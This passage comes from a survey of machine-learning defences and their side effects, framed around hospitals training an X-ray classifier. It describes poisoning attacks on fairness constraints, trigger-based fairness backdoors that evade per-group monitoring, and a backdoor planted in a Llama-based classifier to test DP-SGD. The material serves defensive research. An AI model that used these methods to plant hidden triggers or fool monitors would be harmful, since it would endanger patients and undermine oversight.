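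Chang and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Their strongest attack put most of the poisoned records in the smallest combination of group and label. Unconstrained models got almost all of these records wrong, which means they had ignored them, while models with an allowed gap of 0.01 got about 20 percent right. The constrained models lost most of their accuracy on the majority group.

Chang and colleagues removed hard-to-classify records from the clean data and let the attacker add them back, which probably enlarged the effect.

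Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, found the same pattern on COMPAS with their own attack, though the gaps were smaller. When they tightened the allowed gap from 0.12 to 0.05, the gap on test data under attack rose from 0.13 to 0.19. They also let the attacker alter features, which raised the stricter model's gap from 0.08 to 0.21 and lowered its accuracy by 5 points.

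A fairness constraint's fragility depends on what it equalises. In *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) calculated how much accuracy a constrained model must lose when an attacker controls a share $\alpha$ of the training data. Earlier theory by Konstantinov and Lampert had suggested that the loss could be large even for mild constraints. Blum and colleagues showed that a model can avoid much of this loss if its predictions for some people are replaced with the result of a weighted coin toss.

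If the constraint requires equal rates of positive answers, the loss is then proportional to $\alpha$, which is no worse than without a constraint. If it requires equal detection rates among true positives, the loss grows with $\sqrt{\alpha}$, so 1 percent of poison could reduce accuracy by about 10 percent. The loss is worst under equalized odds, because on some datasets a small amount of poison causes a large loss that no algorithm can avoid. This is a problem for the hospitals, since equalized odds suits diagnosis best. They would also struggle to justify deciding a patient's diagnosis at random.

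Blum and colleagues also calculated how far poison can distort a group's apparent rate of positive answers. For a group that makes up a share $r$ of the data, the largest possible shift is

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)r + \alpha}$$

which is the poison's share of the group when the attacker puts all of it there. With 1 percent poison, the rate for a group that makes up half the data can shift by 2 percentage points, but for a group that makes up 5 percent it can shift by 17. A model can therefore look perfectly even-handed on the training data and still treat a small group very differently in use.

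### Monitoring each group

Measuring errors separately for each group is the easiest defence. It works against most of the attacks above because they leave a visible gap between the groups' error rates, but it requires trustworthy test labels. If a contractor relabelled pneumonia as "no finding" in both the training and test scans, a model that missed those cases would appear to be correct.

The test also needs enough ill patients from each group. If the model misses 10 percent of cases in a group, a test on 50 ill patients from that group could easily show a miss rate from 2 to 18 percent. With 1,000 ill patients, the range is about 8 to 12 percent. The hospitals should therefore pool their test results, particularly for combinations such as young women from one ethnic group, where an attacker has the best chance of going undetected.

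A backdoor can defeat this kind of monitoring by keeping the gap between groups small until a trigger appears. *BadFair* (2024) did this with text classifiers, and the usual backdoor detectors missed it. *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026) built a similar backdoor into models that take both images and text. On a set of skin images, the accuracy gap between groups stayed below 1.5 percentage points on ordinary inputs. With the trigger, it was above 27 points, even after two further rounds of training by the model's new owner. Standard backdoor defences reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

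Luo and Shu assume that the attacker trains the whole model and publishes it for others to download, so a hospital that trains its own model from a trusted starting point avoids this attack. Someone also has to put the trigger into patients' records. If that happens often enough to harm many people, hospitals could find the gap in accuracy between groups by comparing the model's answers in daily use with later confirmed diagnoses for each group.

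### Cleaning the data and training robustly

Anchoring and the Proportional Fairness Attack both use copies or near-copies of real records, often with the opposite label. Searching for near-identical records with conflicting labels would catch the simplest versions of these attacks, as it would for poisoning that exposes other people's records.

General outlier filters are less reliable. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, tested two of them on US census data, using a linear model constrained to identify positive cases correctly at the same rate for women and men. Their attack added 10 percent poisoned data. When the poisoned records were marked as women's, a filter that removes records far from others with the same label reduced the model's accuracy from 76.8 percent to 65.5 percent.

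Xu and colleagues explain that their poisoned records lie close to the average for their label, so they blend in with other records with that label, but they stand out among those from the same group. For example, a scan that resembles pneumonia in old men may look normal among all pneumonia scans but odd among those of young women. Their defence, Robust Fair Classification (RFC), uses this difference.

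1. For each combination of group and label, the program finds the direction in which the records vary most.
2. It proposes removing the tenth of the records that lie furthest out in that direction, and separately the tenth furthest out in the opposite direction.
3. It retrains the model without each proposed set and measures accuracy and fairness on a small clean dataset.
4. It permanently removes the set whose removal helps most, then starts again.

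The table shows results when the poisoned records were marked as men's. The gap is the difference between men and women in the share of actual positives the model finds. SEVER, the other general filter, removes records with unusual gradients. *FR-Train* (2020) is a robust training method that uses a clean dataset to tell poisoned records from genuine ones and also enforces fairness.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Gap, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Gap, attacked |
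|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 0.04 | 79.6% | 0.20 |
| SEVER | 81.2% | 0.04 | 77.3% | 0.06 |
| FR-Train | 80.5% | 0.05 | 76.6% | 0.04 |
| RFC | 81.1% | 0.04 | 80.8% | 0.05 |

All three defences kept the fairness gap small, so Xu and colleagues are too harsh when they describe SEVER as greatly vulnerable. But only RFC also preserved accuracy. RFC also withstood a variant of the attack designed to evade it by keeping the poisoned data close to each group's average. On COMPAS, the attack hardly widened the gap even without a defence, so that test is weak evidence that a defence protects fairness.

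The evidence for all these defences is thin. Xu and colleagues tested only linear models on two datasets, and they designed both the defence and the attack meant to defeat it. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) reports that its training method recovered some accuracy after an attacker flipped 10 percent of one group's labels, but it calls these results preliminary. In 2020 Mehrabi and colleagues left defences to later work, and Chan and Tong still tested none in 2025. *Reproducibility Study of "Robust Fair Clustering"* is a rare independent check. It confirmed both an attack and a defence, but for algorithms that sort unlabelled records into clusters, which are quite different from a model that diagnoses patients.

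RFC and FR-Train also depend on a clean dataset that the attacker can't alter. A few thousand scans with carefully confirmed diagnoses, covering every group the hospitals care about, would probably help the hospitals more than any particular algorithm. The hospitals would need the same scans for monitoring.

### Certificates

Xu and colleagues prove only that poison far enough from a group's genuine records will tend to get higher outlier scores. This result doesn't limit how unfair the final model can be.

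General poisoning certificates, such as those of Sosnin and colleagues, could put an upper limit on the gap in detection between groups if the hospitals counted the guaranteed answers separately for each group. For example, a certificate might guarantee that the model finds 150 of the 200 ill women in a trusted test set and misses 20, leaving 30 uncertain. The model would then find between 75 and 90 percent of these women, whatever an attacker did within the limits the certificate assumes. If the same count for men gives 86 to 94 percent, the gap can't exceed 19 percentage points.

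That margin is wide, and it would probably be widest for small groups. A model has fewer examples of these groups to learn from, so a few poisoned records can change more of its answers about them, and the certificate would leave more of those answers uncertain.

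## What does a defence against one attack do to the other risks?

Researchers look for side effects by training two models on the same data, one with a defence and one without, and running an attack on both that the defence doesn't target. Most of these experiments use image classifiers trained on one central pool of data. Many date from 2019 to 2021, when attacks were weaker and the models often fitted their training data more closely than a careful developer would now accept. The experiments therefore often establish the direction of an effect better than its size.

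### Adversarial training and membership inference

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six training methods that defend against evasion. Three train on adversarial examples, and three train against a proven worst case. All six made membership inference easier on photographs of faces, clothing and everyday objects. On faces, the attack's advantage over random guessing was up to 4.5 times as large as it was against undefended models.

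The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for the method of Mądry and colleagues and for a variant called TRADES. TRADES trains on ordinary images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the model's output.

| | Ordinary training | Mądry's method | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, new images | 95.0 | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| Accuracy under attack, training images | 0 | 96.1 | 76.1 |
| Accuracy under attack, new images | 0 | 46.6 | 46.5 |
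| Correct guesses about membership | 57.4 | 75.7 | 67.1 |

The two middle rows largely explain the last one. Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer when someone alters an image, but the model learns this far better for training images than for new ones. An attacker can exploit the difference by altering an image with PGD and guessing "member" if the model still classifies it correctly and "non-member" otherwise. Against Mądry's method, this rule is right for 96.1 percent of members and 53.4 percent of non-members, an average of 74.7 percent. Song and colleagues did slightly better by using the model's confidence on the altered image.

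Equally robust defences can leak different amounts. TRADES gave the same accuracy under attack on new images but leaked less, because its robustness on the training images was closer to its robustness on new ones. More training data should narrow this gap further. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof that a larger training set reduces the leak. They also cite evidence that larger models leak more, which is a problem because adversarial training needs large models to work well.

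Song and colleagues measured average accuracy, which is a poor guide to how many people an attacker could identify with confidence. Their models were also overfitted by current standards, and Jebreel and Sánchez found much less leakage from models with less overfitting. This finding is encouraging for robust models too, but it concerns unaltered images. An attacker who alters the images first may still find a wide gap between the model's performance on training images and on new ones.

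The hospitals could also combine the two defences, as *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) does. DP-SGD's guarantee still holds under adversarial training as long as the program makes each adversarial example from only one record and the current parameters, because clipping then still limits what that record can contribute. However, the hospitals would have to accept the accuracy losses of both defences and run a PGD search for every scan in DP-SGD's large batches.

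### Adversarial training and reconstructed faces

In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs what a typical member of a class looks like. This matters most in face recognition, where each class is one person. The attacker needs the model's parameters and an image generator trained on other people's faces. The attacker starts from a random face and uses the model's gradients to adjust the generator until the model classifies the face as the target with high confidence.

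Robust models should be easier to invert. Ordinary models rely partly on faint patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to a person. Small changes to an image can destroy these patterns, so adversarial training makes the model rely more on visible features such as the shape of a face. An attacker who inverts an ordinary model may get an image that the model classifies as the target but that does not look like any particular person.

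Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested this by reversing adversarial training. They rewarded a face-recognition model for relying on fragile patterns. This cut the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the target from 84 to 6.5 percent, but it also made the model easier to evade. Three existing defences against inversion had unintentionally done the same. For each percentage point by which they reduced reconstruction, accuracy under attack fell by between 0.31 and 5.4 points, depending on how much the attacker could change an image.

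Adversarially trained models at first seemed to leak much less than their robustness would suggest. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, traced much of this gap to how researchers measure leakage. For one adversarially trained model, the usual classifier recognised 43 percent of the reconstructed faces, while a classifier that was itself adversarially trained recognised 90 percent.

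Smith and colleagues also adapted the attack by changing its loss function and taking steps ten times as large. Its success rate rose from 10.5 to 69.2 percent against the NegLS defence and from 40.1 to 87.3 percent against the Trap-MID defence. Using the stronger attack and the robust classifier also improved the fit of a formula that predicts leakage from accuracy and robustness. Across 13 kinds of model, the fit rose from 0.32 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. They leave open whether any practical defence can reduce reconstruction without losing robustness.

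This matters little for the ten hospitals. Their model has two classes, so an inversion attack would produce something like an average pneumonia scan, which would not identify any patient.

Adversarial training doesn't clearly affect attribute inference. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), which presents a software library for testing side effects, tested this on census records and photographs of faces. On the census data, the attacker's accuracy rose from 58.6 to at most 60.6 percent for race, and from 65.1 to 67.4 percent for sex. On the faces, accuracy rose at some settings for race and fell slightly for sex, but the training had not made those models very robust.

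The effect on poisoning is also uncertain. A robust model ignores small changes to an image, which could protect it from poison built from them. However, Duddu and colleagues cite an attack that gets around this by altering the features that robust models rely on.

### Adversarial training and unequal robustness

Adversarial training also benefits some classes more than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with an adversarially trained one. The dataset has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of images in some classes can't explain the results. The table shows errors in percent.

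| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ordinary images | 11.3 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial training, ordinary images | 34.8 | 26.9 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Ordinary training, under attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 82.7 | 66.4 | 34.3 | 40.8 |

Cats lost the most accuracy on ordinary images and gained the least protection.

Xu and colleagues explain this with two classes, one of which varies more than the other. Suppose a model gives each scan a single score. Healthy scans score around −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and pneumonia scans score around 2 with a standard deviation of 2. If both kinds are equally common, the best cut-off is −0.34, which gives false alarms for 4.8 percent of healthy patients and misses 12.1 percent of those with pneumonia.

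Now suppose an attacker can shift any score by 1 in the wrong direction. The cut-off with the fewest errors under attack is 0.24. On untouched scans, that cut-off raises false alarms for 1.3 percent of healthy patients but misses 18.9 percent of ill ones. A shift of 1 is a full standard deviation for healthy scans but only half of one for pneumonia scans, so the cut-off moves away from the healthy scores to protect them, and more ill patients are missed.

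Xu and colleagues tried two repairs, giving more weight to errors on weak classes and training those classes against larger changes. Weighting alone mostly reduced one kind of error within a class while increasing another. Using both repairs narrowed the gap between classes without closing it. The worst class's error under attack fell from 82.7 to 69.5 percent, but the average error on ordinary images rose from 15.5 to 17.0 percent.

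*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found similar gaps across datasets and model designs, and found that weighting the classes lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *GF-Score* (2026) lists further attempted fixes published up to 2026, including one that adjusts the strength of the training attack for each class.

These experiments compare kinds of object, not groups of people. If scans of older patients vary more than those of younger ones, adversarial training would probably widen the gap between the two groups, but the hospitals would have to measure that on their own patients.

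### DP-SGD and small groups

In the earlier example of three scans with gradients of length 0.5, 1 and 4, clipping at 1 cut the third scan's gradient by three quarters. Rare cases often have long gradients, so clipping tends to reduce their influence on the model the most.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) measured how DP-SGD affects accuracy on handwritten digits. They cut the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. A model trained without DP-SGD recognised 99 percent of twos and 97 percent of eights. A model trained with DP-SGD, at a privacy budget of 6.2, recognised 98 percent of twos but only 77 percent of eights.

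Accuracy on the eights was 93 percent with either clipping or noise alone, so most of the damage came from combining them. The eights' long gradients could outweigh the noise if they weren't clipped, and when there was no noise, even clipped gradients could slowly adjust the parts of the model that other digits don't use. With both, the gradients for eights still had an average length of 110 before clipping at the end of training. Clipping them to a length of 1 removed about 99 percent of that, and the noise obscured much of the rest.

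DP-SGD also reduced accuracy unequally across groups of people. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used it to train a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, accuracy fell more for the darker-skinned faces. In a test on tweets, it fell more for African-American English than for standard American English. Larger batches narrowed the accuracy gap between digits but used more of the privacy budget, and longer training didn't help.

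The survey *Taming the Triangle* (2023) cites evidence that the gap between groups appears even when they are nearly equal in size and the privacy guarantee is loose. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical study, derives three causes: unequal group sizes, harsher clipping for groups with longer gradients, and weaker features in some groups' data, which the noise hides more easily.

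De Oliveira and colleagues (2023) argued that DP-SGD widened accuracy gaps mostly because of poor settings. Earlier researchers had reused learning rates and other settings that suited ordinary training, and tuning them for DP-SGD seemed to remove much of the harm. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six datasets with a privacy budget of 5. Before tuning, DP-SGD significantly widened the accuracy gap on four of them. Tuning narrowed the gap on two of those four and brought it back to the level of ordinary training on only one.

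The results, including which datasets showed worse fairness, also depended on the measure. Equalized odds, which suits diagnosis, got worse on three of the five datasets where it applied. Tuning fixed this on one of the three. It also raised overall accuracy every time, so it is worth doing, but each trial run on private data can leak a little more about the patients.

### Repairs for DP-SGD

The three scans also show why this problem is hard to fix. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes giving each group its own clipping limit. If the limit for the third scan's group were 4, that scan's gradient would keep its full length. But removing the scan could then change the sum by 4, so the program would have to add four times as much noise for the same privacy budget. The method also requires group labels during training.

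Another repair, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, shrinks all the gradients by the same factor. Dividing by 4 turns the lengths into 0.125, 0.25 and 1. The third scan keeps its 73 percent share, but if all three gradients point the same way, their sum is only 1.4, compared with 2.5 after clipping. The noise stays the same, so it hides more of what the scans have in common. In tests by Demelius and colleagues, this method narrowed the accuracy gap on two of six datasets after tuning. It seldom made things worse, so it is reasonable to try.

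Some versions of DP-SGD adjust the clipping limit during training. If most gradients shrink, the limit can fall with them and clip the remaining large ones even more. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) prevents this by setting a minimum for the limit. This significantly improved accuracy for the worst-off class, but the minimum is another setting to tune.

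A developer can also use PATE, a different private method in which separate models learn from separate parts of the private data and vote, with some noise, on labels for public data. A final model then learns from those labels. *Taming the Triangle* reports that PATE produced smaller disparities than DP-SGD at similar levels of privacy. The hospitals could use PATE if they had enough public X-rays, but they would have to choose the number of voting models carefully, because that number affects the disparity.

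### DP-SGD and backdoors

At ordinary privacy budgets, DP-SGD gives almost no guarantee against more than a few poisoned records, but Waheed and colleagues tested whether it helps in practice. They planted a backdoor in a classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, and trained on 67,349 examples to judge the sentiment of short texts. The table shows the percentage of inputs with the trigger that the classifier put in the attacker's chosen class.

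| Poisoned records | No defence | Budget of 8 | Budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 67 | 98.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 97.3 | 98.6 |

With 67 poisoned records and a privacy budget of 8, DP-SGD stopped the attack almost completely and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. It had no effect on the attack when there were 3,367 poisoned records.

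The pattern arises because poisoned gradients add up. Suppose each batch contains 1 percent of the records, the clipping limit is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A batch then has 0.67 poisoned records on average if there are 67 in total, and 34 if there are 3,367. Poisoned records all train the model towards the same behaviour, so their gradients point in roughly the same direction. The noise can hide a combined gradient of 0.67 but not one of 34. It hides the combined gradient of 67 patients with a rare disease just as well, so the noise that protects against small poisoning attacks also harms small groups.

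The attackers in this experiment didn't adapt to DP-SGD, and one who knew about it could add more poisoned data. Waheed and colleagues also cite a study in which private models were more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones, and an analysis that attributes the protection to clipping alone. The hospitals can treat any resistance to backdoors from DP-SGD as a bonus, but they shouldn't rely on it.

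### DP-SGD and evasion

Researchers disagree about whether private models are easier to fool. Duddu and colleagues cite work in which DP-SGD left training records closer to the model's decision boundary, so smaller changes could push them across it. DP-SGD also made the loss change more abruptly around each input, which can help an attacker. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* also concludes that DP-SGD harms robustness.

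Bu and Zhang, however, found that DP-SGD can produce robust models with the right hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. Both findings could be correct, because the clipping limit, noise and learning rate all affect where the boundary ends up.

Some of the apparent robustness is false. Duddu and colleagues report that DP-SGD can mask gradients, so that PGD fails but attacks that don't use gradients still succeed. To find out whether a private model resists evasion, a developer has to test that particular model and include attacks that don't use gradients.

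### Fairness constraints and privacy

A fairness constraint can weaken privacy for the people it is meant to help. According to Duddu and colleagues, Chang and Shokri found in 2021 that fairness constraints made membership inference easier, especially for the disadvantaged group.

A fairness constraint gives more weight to small groups, and a model may satisfy it by memorising their records. Suppose the training data contain only 20 scans of young women with pneumonia. An unconstrained model uses general patterns to classify 12 of them correctly, along with 90 percent of the scans of men with pneumonia. To match that rate, a constrained model must classify 18 of the 20 correctly. If it can't find a better general pattern, it has to memorise six scans. Those six patients are then easier to identify as members of the training set, and the model is no more accurate for new patients in their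 group.

The leak grows with the size of the model. It also grows with the size of the dataset if the small group's share stays the same. These findings concern equalized odds, and Duddu and colleagues say it is unclear whether other fairness constraints have the same effect.

More scans of young women would deal with the cause, since the model could then learn a general pattern. Adding differential privacy is difficult because, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out, some common ways of helping small groups invalidate DP-SGD's privacy calculations. If the program counts a record three times, for example, removing that record can change the sum by three times the clipping limit, so the stated privacy budget is wrong unless the developer adds more noise. Tran and colleagues built a fairness constraint into private training, but Demelius and colleagues report that DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which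 has no such constraint, gave better results.

Fairness constraints can also improve privacy by making attribute inference harder. In the invented hospital figures used earlier, the model flags 30 percent of men and 19 percent of women. An attacker who knows only that the model flagged a patient can guess "man" and be right 61 percent of the time. If the model satisfies statistical parity (also called demographic parity), it flags both groups at the same rate, and the guess is right only half the time. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof and experiments showing this benefit.

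Equalized odds doesn't give the same protection. Even a perfectly accurate model would flag 25 percent of these men and 20 percent of these women, so the attacker would be right 56 percent of the time. For diagnosis, statistical parity therefore hides a patient's sex better than equalized odds, but it isn't the best constraint for patient care. It may also fail against an attacker who knows how the developer enforced it. Duddu and colleagues cite an attack that used this knowledge to infer sensitive attributes from a constrained model.

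They also found in their own experiment that a fairness constraint made it harder to work out a person's confidential details from the model's output. They expected this benefit to matter only when the model takes few attributes as input, which would exclude models that analyse X-rays.

The effects on security are worse. Constrained models can be easier to poison, as described in the previous section. Duddu and colleagues also cite evidence that they are easier to evade, because the constraint moves the decision boundary closer to many of the training records.

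### Outlier removal

A developer might try to protect the most exposed patients by deleting their records and retraining the model. This protects those patients but exposes others. Researchers call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed records reveals another. According to Duddu and colleagues, the effect didn't depend on the size of the model, the amount of data or the number of duplicates.

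Part of the reason is probably that one record can keep the model from memorising another. Suppose two patients have the same rare lung deformity, one extreme and one milder. While both scans are in the data, the model can learn something about the milder scan from the extreme one. If the hospitals delete the extreme scan, the milder scan is the only example left, and the model has to memorise it. Duddu and colleagues report the same pattern for attribute inference.

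Deleting more layers of outliers doesn't solve the problem, and each round lowers accuracy on rare cases. Differential privacy is a better remedy because it also protects the records that become exposed only after others are deleted. If the hospitals delete outliers for another reason, such as suspected poisoning, they should measure everyone's exposure again after retraining.

Outlier filters also remove too many records from minorities. Duddu and colleagues cite a study in which adding more data led the filter to mark even more minority records as outliers. Suppose 2,000 of the hospitals' 100,000 scans come from a small group, and the filter is five times as likely to remove one of these scans as any other. If it removed 1,000 scans in total, it would take 4.6 percent of the small group's scans and 0.9 percent of the rest.

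Robust Fair Classification compares each record with others from the same group. This should reduce the harm, but the evidence so far comes only from linear models.

A filter can also help against evasion if the hospitals apply it to new scans before the model processes them, since some adversarial examples look unusual. This protection is weak because an attacker who knows about the filter can look for changes that pass it.

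### The effects side by side

The table shows the direction of each effect for classifiers. "Raised" means the defence increases the risk, and "disputed" means the evidence conflicts.

| Defence | Evasion | Poisoning | Membership inference | Data extraction or reconstruction | Attribute inference | Group disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | intended target | disputed | raised | raised | tested, no clear change | raised (shown mainly for classes of object) |
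| DP-SGD | disputed | disputed (lowered for few poisoned records) | intended target | intended target | lowered | raised on most datasets |
| Fairness constraints | raised | raised | raised under equalized odds | lowered for inputs with few attributes | lowered under statistical parity | intended target |
| Outlier removal | lowered if it also screens inputs | intended target | raised for the remaining records | untested | raised for the remaining records | raised |

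## Can conflicts between defences be predicted before a model is trained?

Testing every defence against every risk takes many training runs. In their survey of side effects, Duddu and colleagues paired seven kinds of defence with eight kinds of risk and found no published test for 14 of the 56 pairs. They also proposed a way to fill such gaps by reasoning from what researchers already know.

Their proposal rests on a conjecture that side effects arise because defences and attacks both depend on overfitting and memorisation. Overfitting is a property of the whole model, while memorisation concerns a single record, so one can occur without the other. If the hospitals buy a noisier scanner, their model may do worse on new scans without having memorised any patient. A model can also memorise one odd scan and still be as accurate on new patients as on old ones. Large models trained on real data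 usually both overfit and memorise.

### The shared factors

Duddu and colleagues list eight factors that influence overfitting or memorisation. Four of them do most of the work:

- **Rare records:** how much of the training data belongs to kinds of example that seldom occur. Models tend to memorise these.
- **Distance to the decision boundary:** how far a record would have to change before the model gave it a different label. Records near the boundary are easier to push across it, and the model is more likely to have memorised them.
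- **Distinguishable outputs:** how differently the model behaves on two sets of records, such as training records and new ones, or men and women.
- **Capacity:** how many parameters the model has, and so how much it can memorise.

The other four are the size of the training set, the number of input attributes, the smoothness of the loss, and how much the model relies on stable features, which still predict the label when the data come from a different source.

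To predict a side effect, a developer takes four steps.

1. List the factors that matter to both the defence and the attack.
2. For each factor, check whether it rises or falls as the defence becomes more effective, and whether it rises or falls as the attack becomes more effective. If the two directions match, the factor suggests that the defence raises the risk. If they differ, it suggests that the defence lowers it.
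3. Combine the suggestions. If they disagree, follow the dominant factor, which takes expert knowledge to identify.
4. Run an experiment to see whether the remaining factors change the result.

The table applies the first two steps to adversarial training and membership inference.

| Factor | More effective adversarial training goes with | More effective membership inference goes with | Suggested effect on the risk |
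|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training set | larger | smaller | lower |
| Rare records | fewer | more | lower |
| Reliance on stable features | more | less | lower |
| Distance of training records to boundary | larger | smaller | lower |
| Difference between outputs on training records and others | larger | larger | higher |
| Capacity | larger | larger | higher |

Experiments show that adversarial training makes membership inference easier. Four of the six factors suggest the opposite, so a majority vote among the factors would give the wrong answer.

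The prediction is correct only because of the third step. Duddu and colleagues discount factors that don't change when a developer applies the defence. For example, adversarial training works better with more data but doesn't add any. They treat the smoothness of the loss, the distance to the boundary and the distinguishability of outputs as dominant. Most inference attacks exploit differences in outputs, so in this case distinguishability leads them to predict a higher risk.

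The distance to the boundary probably points the wrong way because, as described earlier, adversarial training protects training images more than new ones.

This example also relies on hindsight. The evidence that adversarial training makes outputs more distinguishable comes from a study that had already found the side effect. Before that study, a developer filling in the table would have lacked the row needed to predict it. Duddu and colleagues report that their guideline agrees with most published results, but its entries are largely based on those same results.

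### Two new predictions

Predictions about untested pairs are better evidence, and Duddu and colleagues tested two, which they chose because they already had the code.

One prediction was that a fairness constraint would make it harder to reconstruct a person's details from the output of a model with few input attributes. The attack exploits differences in outputs between groups, and a fair model has smaller differences. When a model has many input attributes, reconstruction is hard even without the constraint.

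The test used US census records and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. To make the model fair, the researchers trained a second network to predict people's race and sex from the model's output, and trained the model to make those predictions fail. The attacker then trained a decoder to reconstruct the inputs from the outputs. With ten attributes, the decoder's error was 0.85 for the ordinary model and 0.95 for the fair one. With 20 attributes, it was 0.93 for both. These results matched the prediction, though fairness training reduced the ten-attribute model's accuracy from 84.4 to 78.0 percent.

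Duddu and colleagues' other prediction was that explanations would help an attacker infer the make-up of the training data. Explanations show how much each attribute of an input contributed to the model's answer, and developers release them partly so that people can spot discrimination. Duddu and colleagues predicted that the leak would grow with the model's capacity and shrink with the number of attributes.

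In the test, an attacker who saw only explanations had to distinguish a model trained on data with 50 percent women from one trained on data with a different percentage of women. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses when the second model's data had 10 percent women, for two common methods of producing explanations. Random guesses would be correct 50 percent of the time.

| Model | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
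|---|---|---|
| 15 attributes | 81.1 | 65.4 |
| 35 attributes | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| 5,762 parameters | 47.6 | 53.3 |
| 733,314 parameters | 69.9 | 74.1 |

Both trends were as predicted. The experiment shows that explanations leak some information about the training data, but not how much they add to what an attacker could learn from the model's predictions alone.

Two correct yes-or-no predictions are weak evidence for a general method, since random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. The correct predictions about attributes and capacity strengthen the evidence somewhat. Both tests used the same census data and small networks.

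### Where the guideline fails

Duddu and colleagues consider the shared factors too few or too weak for a confident prediction in eight pairs of defence and risk. Five of these pairs involve poisoning. Explanations and evasion have no shared factor.

The guideline also wrongly predicts two side effects that matter a great deal to the hospitals. Adversarial training and DP-SGD can both widen the gap between groups. The only listed factor they share with group disparity is rare records, which suggests that both would narrow the gap. Duddu and colleagues explain that this factor counts rare classes, such as an unusual disease, and a rare class does not necessarily belong to a minority group.

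That entry has another problem. It indicates that both defences work less well on data with many rare records, but the guideline treats this as if the defences made rare records less common, which they don't. The same ambiguity affects model capacity and training set size, so a developer using the guideline should first check whether the defence changes a factor or merely benefits from it.

Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown correlation, not causation. They suggest that developers could remove a side effect by changing a factor linked to it, for example by adding varied copies of the training data, balancing the classes or pruning the model (removing some of its parameters). Each remedy works only if the factor it changes causes the side effect.

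### When one defence disables another

Even if a developer knows how each defence affects each risk, two defences may not work together. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, studied this problem using methods for proving who owns a model. In one such method, watermarking, the owner adds out-of-place images with chosen labels to the training data, and the model memorises them. If a suspect model gives those images the same labels, it is probably a copy.

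This kind of watermark is a backdoor that the model's owner plants, so it needs a model that can be backdoored. The model has to learn the watermark from a small number of unusual images, which must have large gradients to have any effect, and DP-SGD's clipping and noise suppress those gradients. Szyller and Asokan trained over 1,000 models on three datasets of small images. They counted a pair of defences as conflicting if accuracy or robustness fell by more than 10 percentage points, or if watermark recognition fell by more than 30. DP-SGD conflicted with this watermark on all three datasets.

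Researchers looked for settings that would preserve both defences and found none. Redesigning the ownership check removed its conflict with DP-SGD but not with adversarial training.

### Def\Con

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) presents Def\Con, a flowchart based on the reasons for such conflicts. It groups defences by whether they change the data before training, the training procedure, or the finished model and its inputs and outputs. The stage alone isn't enough to predict a conflict. The watermark and DP-SGD conflict despite acting at different stages, contrary to an earlier rule that two defences conflict if and only if they act at the same stage.

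Def\Con replaces it with two tests.

If both defences act at the same stage, they conflict when the later one overwrites the earlier one's changes. This happens if the later defence alters the whole model or every training record, but not if it alters only a few records or answers, or none.

If two defences act at different stages, the developer checks whether the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes, on purpose or as a side effect. If it does, the defences conflict. Otherwise they are compatible.

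Suppose the hospitals want to train their model with DP-SGD and also watermark it. If they put the watermark in the training data, they apply it before DP-SGD, and it relies on the model learning a backdoor. DP-SGD weakens backdoors, so Def\Con marks the pair as conflicting, which agrees with the experiments.

The hospitals could instead watermark the model's answers by deliberately returning a wrong label for a small fraction of queries, such as 0.2 percent. A copy trained on those answers would reproduce the errors, which the hospitals could later look for. DP-SGD now comes first and doesn't rely on any weakness, so Def\Con classifies the pair as compatible. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan tested this pair on images of clothing, where copies reproduced 100 percent of the watermarks with or without DP-SGD. On photographs of faces, the figures were 79 percent with DP-SGD and 78 percent without. The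 privacy budget didn't change either, because nothing done to the answers of a differentially private model can weaken its guarantee. But even a few deliberately wrong diagnoses would be unacceptable for the hospitals, and Def\Con doesn't account for this.

Another test shows that one defence can completely undo another. The researchers used training data to give a model a backdoor that served as the owner's watermark. They then fine-tuned the model on clean images, a defence meant to remove attackers' backdoors. Recognition of the watermark on clothing images fell from 99.9 to 10.2 percent, about what guessing among ten kinds of clothing would give.

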